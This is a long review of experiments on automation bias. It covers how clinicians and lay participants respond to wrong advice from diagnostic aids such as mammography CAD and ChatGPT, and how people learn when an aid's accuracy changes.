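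*Computer Aided Detection*, a later handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, adds a subtler possibility. Readers who know that prompts are coming may require stronger evidence to recall a woman on their first look, because they expect the aid to alert them if they are wrong. If the aid then misses the cancer, no prompt leads them to reconsider. These readers could follow the instructions fully, never changing a "recall" to a "no recall" because a prompt was missing, and still miss cancers that they would have recalled without the aid.

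Relying on the absence of marks was also a sensible habit to learn in the trial, where 8% to 25% of the women with unmarked films had cancer, depending on the set, compared with a third of all the women. In Study 1, a third of the women with unmarked films had cancer. Readers seem to have applied what they learned from the old sets to a new one where it no longer held, and nobody had told them that anything was different.

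People disagree about whether readers misuse the aid when they treat its output as evidence. When Alberdi presented the lesion results at a conference in 2008, he described the effect of prompts on readers' suspicion as unintended. According to AuntMinnieEurope, a radiologist in the audience who regularly used CAD objected, "That is exactly what CAD is for." If a prompt can reasonably raise a reader's suspicion, its absence can reasonably lower it, but only by as much as the aid's sensitivity justifies. A reader who does not know that the sensitivity has fallen will give too much weight to the absence of a prompt.

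According to the handbook chapter, experience is unlikely to solve this problem. Readers learn that the aid can fail, but also that it usually doesn't. They will mostly learn to recognise its failures on cancers they can find themselves, where they need its help least. The trial data support this concern. Without the aid, readers missed 14% of the cancers it marked correctly and 57% of those it did not, so the aid tended to miss the cancers that readers found hardest to detect.

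### Skilled readers lost more

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the trial in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* and found signs that the best readers were the most affected by a poor aid. They scored each reader's skill without the aid as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which gives 0 to someone who recalls women at random and 1 to someone who makes no mistakes. They measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the aid.

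The 44 lower-scoring readers gained 1.6 percentage points of sensitivity from the aid on the 45 easier cancers. The six highest-scoring readers lost 14.5 points on the 15 harder ones, most of which the aid failed to mark. These six recalled 40% of the hard cancers without the aid and about 26% with it, slightly below the 29% that the other readers recalled unaided.

This result is based on about 90 decisions by six people, and the researchers chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing where the effects lay. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 3 to 26 points and does not account for that choice. The top six were also selected by their scores without the aid, so some of them will have been lucky in those sessions and would have done worse on a second reading with or without an aid. Povyakalo and colleagues reply that skill scores were not significantly correlated with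 sensitivity, but the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08), and sensitivity is one of the two components of the score.

The 2008 lesion analysis gives a better answer because it calculated readers' skill from the sessions with and without the aid combined. It still estimated that the aid made the best 10% to 20% of readers worse on moderately difficult areas. The aid had marked these areas correctly, so its misses can't explain the loss. The researchers suggest that the many false prompts distracted skilled readers or taught them to be less suspicious of borderline areas with prompts on them.

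## Clinicians given planted wrong advice

The readers in the 2004 CAD study had both a poor aid and hard films, and the researchers could not fully separate their effects. In other experiments, researchers chose which outputs would be wrong and compared clinicians' decisions on those cases with their decisions when the advice was right. The clinicians did not know which outputs were wrong.

To find out whether wrong advice makes doctors less accurate than they are alone, researchers need to know how doctors do without advice. Suppose a doctor is right on 80% of cases with right advice and 50% with wrong advice. If she would also have been right on 50% without any advice, the wrong advice did not lower her accuracy, and the 30-point gap comes entirely from the benefit of right advice.

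### Errors planted in ChatGPT's diagnoses

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases, while the other half saw unaltered recommendations. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 had completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output, so they knew that language models make mistakes. They did not know whether anyone had altered the recommendations they were shown.

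Three assessors who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18 points.

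These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three on which both groups had the same advice. If the planted errors didn't lower scores on those three, the loss on the altered cases was twice as large, about 29 to 37 points, and physicians still named the right diagnosis on somewhat more than half of them. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't separate the effect of getting wrong advice from the effect of not getting correct advice.

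NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the errors don't seem to have discouraged people from using it. But the consultation rate is a weak measure of suspicion, because a physician who looked at one bad recommendation and ignored the rest would presumably still count as having consulted it.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, measured suspicion case by case. Twenty radiology residents read 15 descriptions of breast scans, written by ChatGPT and checked by two radiologists. Each description included an AI estimate of the cancer risk and a short interpretation. The researchers made two versions of every case, one with an estimate that fitted the description and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from that. Each resident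 saw about half the cases with a wrong estimate. For each case, residents graded the finding, chose what to do next, and then rated their confidence in the AI's estimate from 1 to 5.

Residents chose the right management in 84% of cases when the AI's estimate was correct and 67% when it was wrong. Their median confidence in the AI was 4 for correct estimates and 2 for wrong ones, so as a group they could tell the difference to some extent. Among residents in their first three years, confidence fell less, from 4 to 3, but accuracy fell much more, from 77% to 45%. They seem to have doubted the wrong estimates but followed many of them anyway. However, the confidence ratings are not fully independent of the decisions, because someone who has just disagreed with an estimate will tend to report little confidence in it.

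### Answers before and after wrong advice

Clinicians sometimes agree with wrong advice by coincidence, because a case that misleads the AI can mislead them too. Researchers can separate the harm done by the advice from the difficulty of the case by recording each clinician's answer before and after the advice. Küper and colleagues (2025) did this with 223 clinicians, who averaged 15.5 years' experience in dermatology. The clinicians judged 24 cases, five of which came with misleading AI advice. Liu (2026) reanalysed the data in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* and found that accuracy on those five cases fell from 51% before the advice to 44% after it.

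The clinicians therefore got about half of these cases wrong before they saw the AI's advice. Someone who looked only at the final accuracy of 44% would blame the aid for many errors that were the clinicians' own. Accuracy fell by 7 percentage points after the advice (95% confidence interval 5 to 9), or roughly one fewer correct decision for every three clinicians.

Liu also calculated how often clinicians changed their minds. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 85% of the time and switched 15% of the time. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched only 10% of the time. Since they were at least as likely to switch to wrong advice as to right advice, most of their apparent skill at rejecting errors was a reluctance to take any advice.

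Laypeople in a parallel study of art judgements were much easier to persuade than the clinicians. When the advice was wrong, the 244 participants abandoned a right answer in 33% of cases, and when it was right, they corrected a wrong answer in 31%. Their accuracy on misleading cases fell from 51% to 34%. The comparison between the two rates is rough because they are averages over participants, and the cases people start out right on may differ from those they start out wrong on. Still, neither group showed any sign of distinguishing wrong advice from right.

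The low uptake of correct advice also casts doubt on a review's summary. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 healthcare professionals, apparently this one, in which correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely. That must be an odds ratio, because accuracy that starts above 10% can't rise tenfold. Even so, clinicians who accepted correct advice on only a tenth of the cases they had got wrong can't have gained much from it.

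### Wrong prompts and wrong grades on mammograms

Researchers varied the accuracy of mammography aids well before language models. In *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng et al., 2001), seven radiologists read 120 cases in five display modes. One mode had no marks from detection software. In the other four, the software marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and added either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image.

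The radiologists performed better with the most accurate prompts than with none, and their performance fell as the prompts got worse. False marks had more effect on finding masses, while missing marks had more effect on finding clusters of microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits). The radiologists also missed more abnormalities in areas the software left unmarked when the prompts were less accurate.

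In *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*, Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002) studied one radiologist who ignored every region the software had marked and searched only the rest. He found 76% of the abnormalities when there were no prompts, but only 43% to 60% of the unmarked ones when there were prompts. Part of this gap could arise because the software tends to leave the hardest abnormalities unmarked, but that would not explain why he found fewer of the unmarked ones when the researchers raised the number of false marks from 0.5 to 2 per image. The prompts seem to have disrupted his search even though he had no intention of using them.

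In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is. Each mammogram was shown with a grade supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had made up the system, but the radiologists believed it was a newly developed product, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The suggested grades were right on the first ten mammograms, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong on 12 of the next 40.

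Among the least experienced readers, accuracy was 80% when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. This 60-point gap is often quoted as a measure of automation bias, but it combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. The two can't be separated because, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the researchers never measured how the radiologists performed without the system. If beginners would have graded half of these mammograms correctly on their own, for example, then right suggestions raised their accuracy by 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by 30.

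A more recent experiment did include unaided readings. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues, in which ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The errors were the tool's own, but the test set included many of them. The tool had missed the cancer in 14 cases and wrongly marked a healthy woman's mammogram in another 14. On the cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it.

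Yet the readers also recalled fewer of the healthy women whose films the tool had wrongly marked. Median specificity on those cases rose from 21% to 39%, an 18-point fall in false recalls. All readers worked without AI first, so they may have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second session. If so, as little as 14 of the 32 points lost on cancers the tool missed might be due to its failure to mark them. Alternatively, the tool's scores may have reassured the readers. It marked any region scoring 10 or more out of 100, and a reader may take a score of 10 as a sign that the region is probably harmless. On one healthy woman's film with three such low-scoring marks, six of the ten readers flagged something suspicious when they worked alone, but only two did with the tool.

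Eye tracking provided some evidence on whether readers search less when they have an aid, an idea for which Alberdi and colleagues had found no support. On the missed cancers, readers with the tool fixed their gaze slightly less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56), so they spent about a tenth less time looking at fixed points. That reduction seems too small to explain a 32-point loss of sensitivity, unless the lost glances would have landed on the tumour.

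### How far experience protects

If wrong advice succeeds because the user does not know better, experts should resist it. Two of the experiments compared readers by experience:

| Experiment and readers | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: 11 readers, mean 5 months of mammography | 80% | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: 11 readers, mean 13 months | 81% | 25% |
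| Dratsch and colleagues: 5 readers, mean 11 years | 82% | 46% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: 10 residents in years 1–3 | 77% | 45% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: 10 residents in years 4–5 | 91% | 89% |

Experience helped in both, but by very different amounts. Radiologists with an average of 11 years in mammography did far worse when the suggestion was wrong, a result Dratsch called surprising in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Senior residents with much less experience did only slightly worse. Their median confidence in the AI fell from 5 when it was right to 1 when it was wrong, the clearest sign in any of these experiments that participants noticed the bad advice.

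The materials probably explain much of the difference. The residents read typed reports that ChatGPT had written to fit a benign, intermediate or malignant case. Someone who knows the terms can tell that a low risk figure contradicts a report of a typical cancer. The readers in the mammography experiment had to grade real images, where the right category is less obvious and a wrong suggestion is harder to refute. Senior residents may therefore have resisted the wrong estimates because they already knew the answers, not because they were better at judging an AI.

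In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans where the AI had sometimes marked harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 with its false marks. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

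Other results suggest that experts are also vulnerable to wrong advice. Tschandl and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2020 that deliberately faulty advice on skin lesions misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts. The clinicians in Küper's study lost accuracy despite long experience. In the British CAD trial, the most skilled readers seemed to lose the most on hard-to-detect cancers. The groups that apparently resisted wrong advice were all small. Dratsch's experiment had five very experienced readers, and each group in the aneurysm study supplied just 30 readings of falsely marked scans.

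Experts' independence can also lead to errors when the advice is right. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested doctors on Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. Experts were more likely than non-experts to start with the right answer, see the AI agree with it and then change to a wrong one. The reason is unclear, and distrust of the AI is only one possibility.

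A study of ear disease shows that doctors can be sceptical of an aid without being able to tell when it is wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors accepted the AI's recommendation in 66% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. But the professors' final diagnosis was right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected the recommendation.

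### Explanations that persuade

An explanation might help the user spot a wrong output by giving them something to check, or it might make the output more convincing. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with a systematically biased AI model. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. *AI Consilium* also describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses presented to them, even though the explanations contained errors.

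*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared types of explanation by giving 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked without help. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers kept all of GPT-4's errors and planted none.

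Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12 percentage points more often than those without help, the best result of any format. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify the model's errors, but their figures give little support for this. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw almost no explanation. The reasoning made radiologists somewhat more likely to follow correct diagnoses. The model was also right on 16 of the 20 cases with that format, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis.

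Radiologists who saw the ranked list did much worse, giving the model's top diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. But the model's answers were wrong on different cases in each format, and on only four to seven cases per format, so a few especially convincing errors could explain much of the gap. GPT-4 alone also outscored every group of radiologists, so copying all its answers on these cases would have beaten the average radiologist.

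Citations let users check an answer against something other than the model's own words. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answer. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the assistant's answer and sources. They were instructed to judge whether each source supported the assistant's answer, regardless of whether they thought that answer was right, and could then change their own. The assistant's errors again occurred naturally rather than being planted. The physicians' accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

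These physicians were more selective than those in Küper's study. They adopted the assistant's answer in 64% of cases where they had been wrong and it was right, and abandoned their own answer in 35% of cases where they had been right and it was wrong. Their resistance to wrong answers depended heavily on the citations. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no source supported the assistant's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one source did.

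Those 48 decisions suggest that physicians can catch a wrong answer by checking its sources, and that a source that seems to support the answer can make them less wary of it. But the researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. A physician who already found the wrong answer plausible may have read the sources more generously, despite the instructions, so judging a source supportive could be a result of being persuaded as well as a cause.

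### Recognising a poor aid

All these experiments test whether clinicians catch individual wrong outputs. Most can't test whether clinicians recognise a decline, because the researchers scatter the errors throughout the session and the aid does not get worse. Many sessions are also too short for such a test. An ideal observer who learned every right answer would need about six cases to tell an aid that is right half the time from one that is right 90% of the time, and the ChatGPT trial had only six cases.

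Existing data from the breast-imaging experiment could help show whether residents began to suspect the AI in general. Its estimates were wrong on about half their cases, in random order, so growing suspicion should have lowered their confidence in its correct estimates as the session went on. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues compared confidence in correct and wrong estimates, but not in early and late ones.

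The system's accuracy did fall during the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, from ten right suggestions out of ten to 28 out of 40. When asked to rate its accuracy, inexperienced readers gave it a median of 9 out of 10, though it had been right on 76% of the 50 mammograms. A rating isn't directly comparable to a percentage, but this one hardly suggests that they had noticed a problem. They had also adopted most of the system's answers, and a reader who agrees with an aid has little reason to doubt it. Even an attentive reader could not have been sure that accuracy had declined, because an aid that is right 80% of the time will get ten cases in a row right about one time in nine.

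Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians a much better chance to judge an AI system as a whole by supplying outcome feedback. They asked 105 physicians recruited online to imagine treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. An AI system had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

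The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. The physicians rated the reliability of the AI's classification at 3.65 on average, on a scale where 3 is neutral and 4 is somewhat reliable.

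Vinas and colleagues conclude that the physicians failed to learn from evidence that the labels were wrong. But the evidence any single physician saw was fairly weak. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of the patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of the first group got the drug, so the physicians' own choices made the labels look accurate. To detect the error, a physician had to compare only treated patients, about 27 with one label and 17 with the other. In groups that small, chance can easily produce a difference of up to 28 percentage points in either direction. Sixty patients were enough to rule out a very large difference between the labels but not a moderate one, so a physician who began by trusting the AI had no strong reason to stop.

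The physicians in a repeat of the experiment, which used a drug that did nothing, are harder to excuse. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without the drug. The 118 physicians gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 respectively, when the right answer was zero. A typical physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, and the two groups recovered at the same rate. That is enough evidence to rule out a benefit of more than about 23 percentage points.

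In both experiments, the rating for patients labelled highly sensitive was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The physicians seem to have judged the drug by its apparent successes without allowing for patients who would have recovered without it. Someone who judges an aid's labels the same way will also find many successes.

Physicians who gave the drug to more of the patients labelled as having low sensitivity also rated it as more effective for those patients, with a correlation of 0.40 when the drug worked. Perhaps going against the AI's labels more often helped them discover that the labels meant nothing. But physicians who doubted the labels from the start would also have treated more of these patients, so the correlation can't show whether the doubt or the treatment came first.

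## Vessel classification with unannounced changes in accuracy

Most of the clinicians in these experiments had little chance of recognising a decline, because they saw few cases or never learned the right answers. Students at the University of Western Australia had a much better chance in three experiments, where they used an aid for 120 or 160 decisions, learned the right answer after each one and then estimated how accurate the aid was. For most of them, the aid's accuracy changed without warning during the session. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reported two of the experiments, and a companion paper reported the third. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) then reanalysed the estimates of 240 participants from all three.

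### The task

Participants classified vessels, which appeared as white circles on a map of sea depths. Each decision had five steps:

1. The display highlighted a vessel, and the participant used a set of rules to assign it to one of six types, such as cargo vessel.
2. The participant stated how likely this answer was to be right.
3. The aid recommended a type, which the participant accepted or rejected.
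4. The participant learned the correct type and whether each of the two answers had been right.
5. On the same screen, the participant used a slider to estimate the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the aid's next answer would be right.

The slider reset to 50% each time, so participants had to set it again. The aid's errors were unrelated to the vessels' features, so participants could not learn which kinds of vessel it tended to misclassify. They could still catch individual errors by applying the rules themselves, but they could judge the aid as a whole only from its record.

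### Three patterns of change

| Experiment | Group | Accuracy of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 90% for 40 decisions, then 75% for 80 |
| 1 | Low | 60% for 40 decisions, then 75% for 80 |
| 2 | Start-high | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55%, for 40 decisions each |
| 2 | Start-low | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95%, for 40 decisions each |
| 2 | Constant | 75% for all 160 decisions |
| 3 | Small drop | 90% for 40 decisions, 70% for 40, then 90% for 80 |
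| 3 | Medium drop | 90% for 40 decisions, 50% for 40, then 90% for 80 |
| 3 | Large drop | 90% for 40 decisions, 30% for 40, then 90% for 80 |

The researchers told participants in Experiment 3 that the aid had been right 90% of the time in the past. They gave the other participants no figure, and they told nobody about the changes in its accuracy.

All the declines lasted long enough to detect. An ideal observer would need about 32 cases to detect the fall from 90% to 75%, 20 for the fall from 90% to 70%, six for the fall to 50%, and three or four for the two steepest. In the 90% phases of Experiment 3, the aid was right on exactly nine of every ten vessels, so a second error in the same set of ten proved that its accuracy had changed. A participant who had worked this out could have detected the drop after three to six cases on average, depending on its size.

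### Why an estimate falls behind

On average, participants' estimates moved towards the aid's true accuracy after a shift, but they lagged behind it and never quite reached it. A simple learning rule from psychology, the delta rule, produces this kind of lag:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The rate, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each outcome moves the estimate. At a rate of 0.1, someone who thinks the aid is right 90% of the time will lower that estimate to 81% after an error and raise it to 91% after a correct answer. If the aid is in fact right 90% of the time, the small rises and occasional large falls roughly cancel out and the estimate stays near 90%.

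If the aid's accuracy then falls to 50%, each case closes, on average, a tenth of the remaining gap between the user's estimate and the true accuracy. The gap starts at 40 points, so the expected estimate after *n* cases is 50 + 40 × 0.9ⁿ. Even though the user adjusts the estimate after every outcome, it is still too high on average, at 64% after ten cases and 55% after 20.

A higher rate shortens the lag but makes the estimate less stable. At a rate of 0.5, a single error would lower the estimate from 90% to 45%. The estimate is in effect a weighted average of all the outcomes the user has seen, in which the latest has a weight equal to the rate and each earlier one counts for less. Psychologists call this greater influence of recent events a recency effect. It was strong in the vessel experiments, where participants gave noticeably higher estimates just after the aid had been right than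 just after it had been wrong.

### Other ways to keep track

Strickland and colleagues compared the delta rule with several other models of how a person might arrive at an estimate.

A Bayesian average combines the user's initial belief with all the aid's right and wrong answers, giving every case equal weight. It assumes that the aid has one true accuracy that never changes. If the aid gets 36 of its first 40 answers right and then 20 of the next 40, a user who averages this way will estimate about 70%, although the aid performed at chance (50%) over the last 40 cases. The estimate falls even more slowly after a longer good record. After 400 cases at 90%, another 40 at 50% would only bring it down to 86%.

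The two-kernel delta rule keeps two running estimates, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly. The user normally answers with the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that the aid has changed.

In the "if it ain't broke, don't fix it" model, from the psychologist Randy Gallistel and colleagues, the user keeps the current estimate until the evidence against it is strong enough. The user then considers whether the aid has changed and, if they decide it has, starts a new estimate from the cases since the change. Later evidence can lead the user to decide that the aid had not changed after all. The estimates stay flat for long periods and then jump. This model is the closest of the models to the sequential tests that an ideal observer would use, and the only one in which the user explicitly decides that the aid has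 changed.

The comparison also included three models in which people recall particular past cases, and a baseline in which they learn nothing and give the same answer throughout, apart from random variation.

### The two-speed rule fitted best

Strickland and colleagues fitted each model to each participant's estimates and scored it with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable settings. The two-kernel delta rule had the best total score in seven of the eight groups. It came second in the start-low group, but would have come first without one participant who answered unusually.

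The ordinary delta rule did fairly well, but a learning rate high enough to explain the strong effect of the latest outcome made the influence of the aid's longer record fade too quickly. The Bayesian average did badly, especially in the large-drop group, because it has no recency effect. In the small-drop group, it did worse than the baseline with no learning.

The design of the slider may have affected the result. In Gallistel's own experiments, the slider stayed where the participant had last left it. Leaving an estimate alone took no effort, so participants may not have reported small revisions, which would make their estimates seem to move in steps. Strickland and colleagues suggest that resetting the slider to 50% may be why the delta rules did better in the vessel task. They also acknowledge that the reset could have pulled answers towards 50%. That might partly explain why the fitted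 starting estimates in Experiment 3 were between 77% and 84%, although participants had just read that the aid was right 90% of the time.

### Speed after small and large drops

The fitted rates show roughly how quickly estimates fell in Experiment 3. The next table applies each group's average settings to the sequence of accuracies its members experienced.

| Drop | Slow estimate before the drop | Slow estimate after 10 cases | Slow estimate after 40 cases | Fast estimate after 10 cases |
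|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 81% | 80% | 78% | 72% |
| 90% to 50% | 86% | 79% | 66% | 62% |
| 90% to 30% | 89% | 69% | 41% | 31% |

In the small-drop group, the two estimates seldom differed by more than the 33-point threshold, so answers would have stayed close to 80% throughout the decline. In the large-drop group, the gap after ten cases averaged 38 points, above the threshold of 29, so most answers would already have followed the fast estimate. The medium-drop group would have switched back and forth between the two estimates.

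These figures describe an imaginary participant with average settings, and real people differed a good deal. Strickland and colleagues found that the learning rates did not vary substantially between groups. The slow rate was 0.01 in the small-drop group and 0.04 in the large-drop group, which could suggest that people learned faster from a larger change, but part of that difference may be chance.

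Hutchinson and colleagues also found that after a period of low accuracy, participants continued to give lower estimates once the aid was performing well again. Slow updating would produce some of this effect even without a lasting loss of trust. With the large-drop settings, a slow estimate that had fallen to 41% would take 40 good cases to climb back to 81% and 80 to reach 88%.

### The weight of the latest outcome

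Across the eight groups, the average slow rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 and the average fast rate from 0.11 to 0.44. The slow estimate therefore differed by 1 to 4 points depending on whether the aid's last answer was right or wrong, and the fast estimate differed by 11 to 44 points.

Suppose both estimates are 90% under the large-drop settings. After one error, the slow estimate falls to 86% and the fast one to 62%. They are not quite far enough apart for the user to switch to the fast estimate, so the user answers 86%. After a second error, the estimates are 83% and 43%, and the user answers 43%. If the aid is then correct once, the gap narrows enough for the answer to return to the slow estimate, now 84%.

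Estimates could also shift when the aid had not changed. In the constant group, whose aid was right 75% of the time throughout, the average model settings imply that one error would lower a participant's estimate from 75% to 42%, and one correct answer would bring it back. Participants' estimates in that group did vary, and only 13% of those whose data clearly favoured one model fitted the baseline with no learning.

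This sensitivity to the aid's recent answers misled participants in the short run. The researchers had fixed the number of correct answers in each set of eight or ten vessels, so an error made the next answer slightly more likely to be right, but participants lowered their estimates of the aid's accuracy after an error. Strickland and colleagues point out that a recency effect can be useful outside the laboratory, for example when a cyberattack suddenly degrades an aid that has long been accurate.

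### Differences between participants

One model clearly beat all the others for 83% of participants. Strickland and colleagues report how these people divided:

| Group | Two-kernel delta rule | Delta rule | "If it ain't broke" | No learning | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 75% | 42% | 15% | 9% | 21% | 12% |
| 60% to 75% | 37% | 15% | 19% | 30% | 0% |
| Start-high | 37% | 11% | 37% | 7% | 7% |
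| Start-low | 22% | 17% | 13% | 17% | 30% |
| Constant | 26% | 9% | 4% | 13% | 47% |
| Small drop | 21% | 5% | 11% | 47% | 16% |
| Medium drop | 48% | 13% | 9% | 26% | 4% |
| Large drop | 17% | 22% | 17% | 4% | 39% |

The two-kernel rule fit best overall, but it did not best describe a majority of participants in any group. The groups are small, so most differences between them mean little. The percentages for the small-drop group, for example, are consistent with a total of 19 people.

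The no-learning results in Experiment 3 are harder to dismiss. Estimates showed no sign of learning in 4% of participants after a large drop in accuracy, 26% after a medium one and 47% after a small one (apparently 1 of 23, 6 of 23 and 9 of 19 people). An ideal observer would have needed only about half of the 40 cases to detect the small drop. These percentages also leave out the people least likely to notice anything, since the researchers had already excluded 20 of the original 260 participants for seeming not to engage with the estimates, for instance by leaving the slider at 50% more than half the time.

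Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found a similar split between people who learn from an AI's record and people who hardly do. Their 200 participants saw moving dots and an AI's judgement of which colour was more common, with its stated confidence. The two colours were equally common, so the confidence was the only clue to whether the AI would be marked right or wrong. For one group this clue was reversed, so high confidence usually meant that the AI was wrong. Participants learned the outcome after each of 50 trials. An ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time, but 44% of this group stayed at or below 60% over the last 20 trials. In the other groups, where high confidence was a good sign, fewer than 15% scored that low. A version of the delta rule described the learning well, and participants who worked out the reversal had much higher learning rates.

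### Lag is not the same as failing to notice

The slow change in participants' estimates does not show that they were slow to notice the declines. If the aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, someone who follows the delta rule at a rate of 0.1 will, on average, estimate 74% five cases later. That is 24 points too high but 16 points lower than before, and this person might well say that the aid had got worse if asked. The slider also concerned only the next answer, so a participant who suspected a temporary fault could reasonably expect the aid to recover, as it did in Experiments 2 and 3, and give a higher figure than its recent answers justified.

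Even an unchanged estimate is ambiguous. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people (not the same 240 as in the vessel task) who used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and reported how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, the new report was identical to the previous one. Some of these people may have learned nothing, but others may have changed their minds by too little to bother reporting, or rounded to a convenient number. Reports were also more likely to change when the outcome was more surprising. A gentle decline in accuracy brings few surprises, so it could change people's opinions for a while before it changed their reports.

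The opposite mistake is to treat every falling estimate as a sign of noticing. The simple delta rule stores only one number, which each new outcome overwrites. A person who learned this way could lower their estimate from 90% to 55% over 20 cases without any record of the old figure to compare with the new one, and might sincerely say at the end of the session that the aid had always been mediocre. The two-kernel rule keeps a kind of record in its slow estimate, and its switch to the fast estimate somewhat resembles an alarm. But in the constant group, that switch would have happened after a single error.

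Researchers also cannot easily use the estimates to work out when a participant noticed a decline. Suppose they took the first estimate at least ten points below a person's usual level as the sign of noticing. In most groups, answers varied around the best model's prediction with a standard deviation of about 14 points, so nearly a quarter of answers would meet this criterion even if the underlying belief had not changed. A typical user would appear to notice a decline within about four cases, whether or not the aid had changed. The constant group could have shown how often this occurs, but a direct question would be better. Participants were not asked whether the aid had changed, although some other researchers have told people to report when an aid gets worse.

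### Whether participants acted on their estimates

Hutchinson and colleagues found that participants were more likely to accept the aid's advice when they rated its accuracy above their confidence in their own answers. This policy is sensible because, when two answers conflict and the errors are independent, the one from the more accurate source is more likely to be right.

Participants' acceptance of an aid's advice need not fall when their estimate of its accuracy does. If the aid's accuracy drops from 90% to 70%, a participant who is 50% confident in their own answer should keep taking its advice, while one who is 80% confident should stop, even if both notice the decline equally well. This could be one reason estimates and acceptance moved further apart in the experiments after participants had experienced low accuracy. Another may be that participants could check a particular recommendation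 against the classification rules, whereas their estimate was about an answer they had not yet seen.

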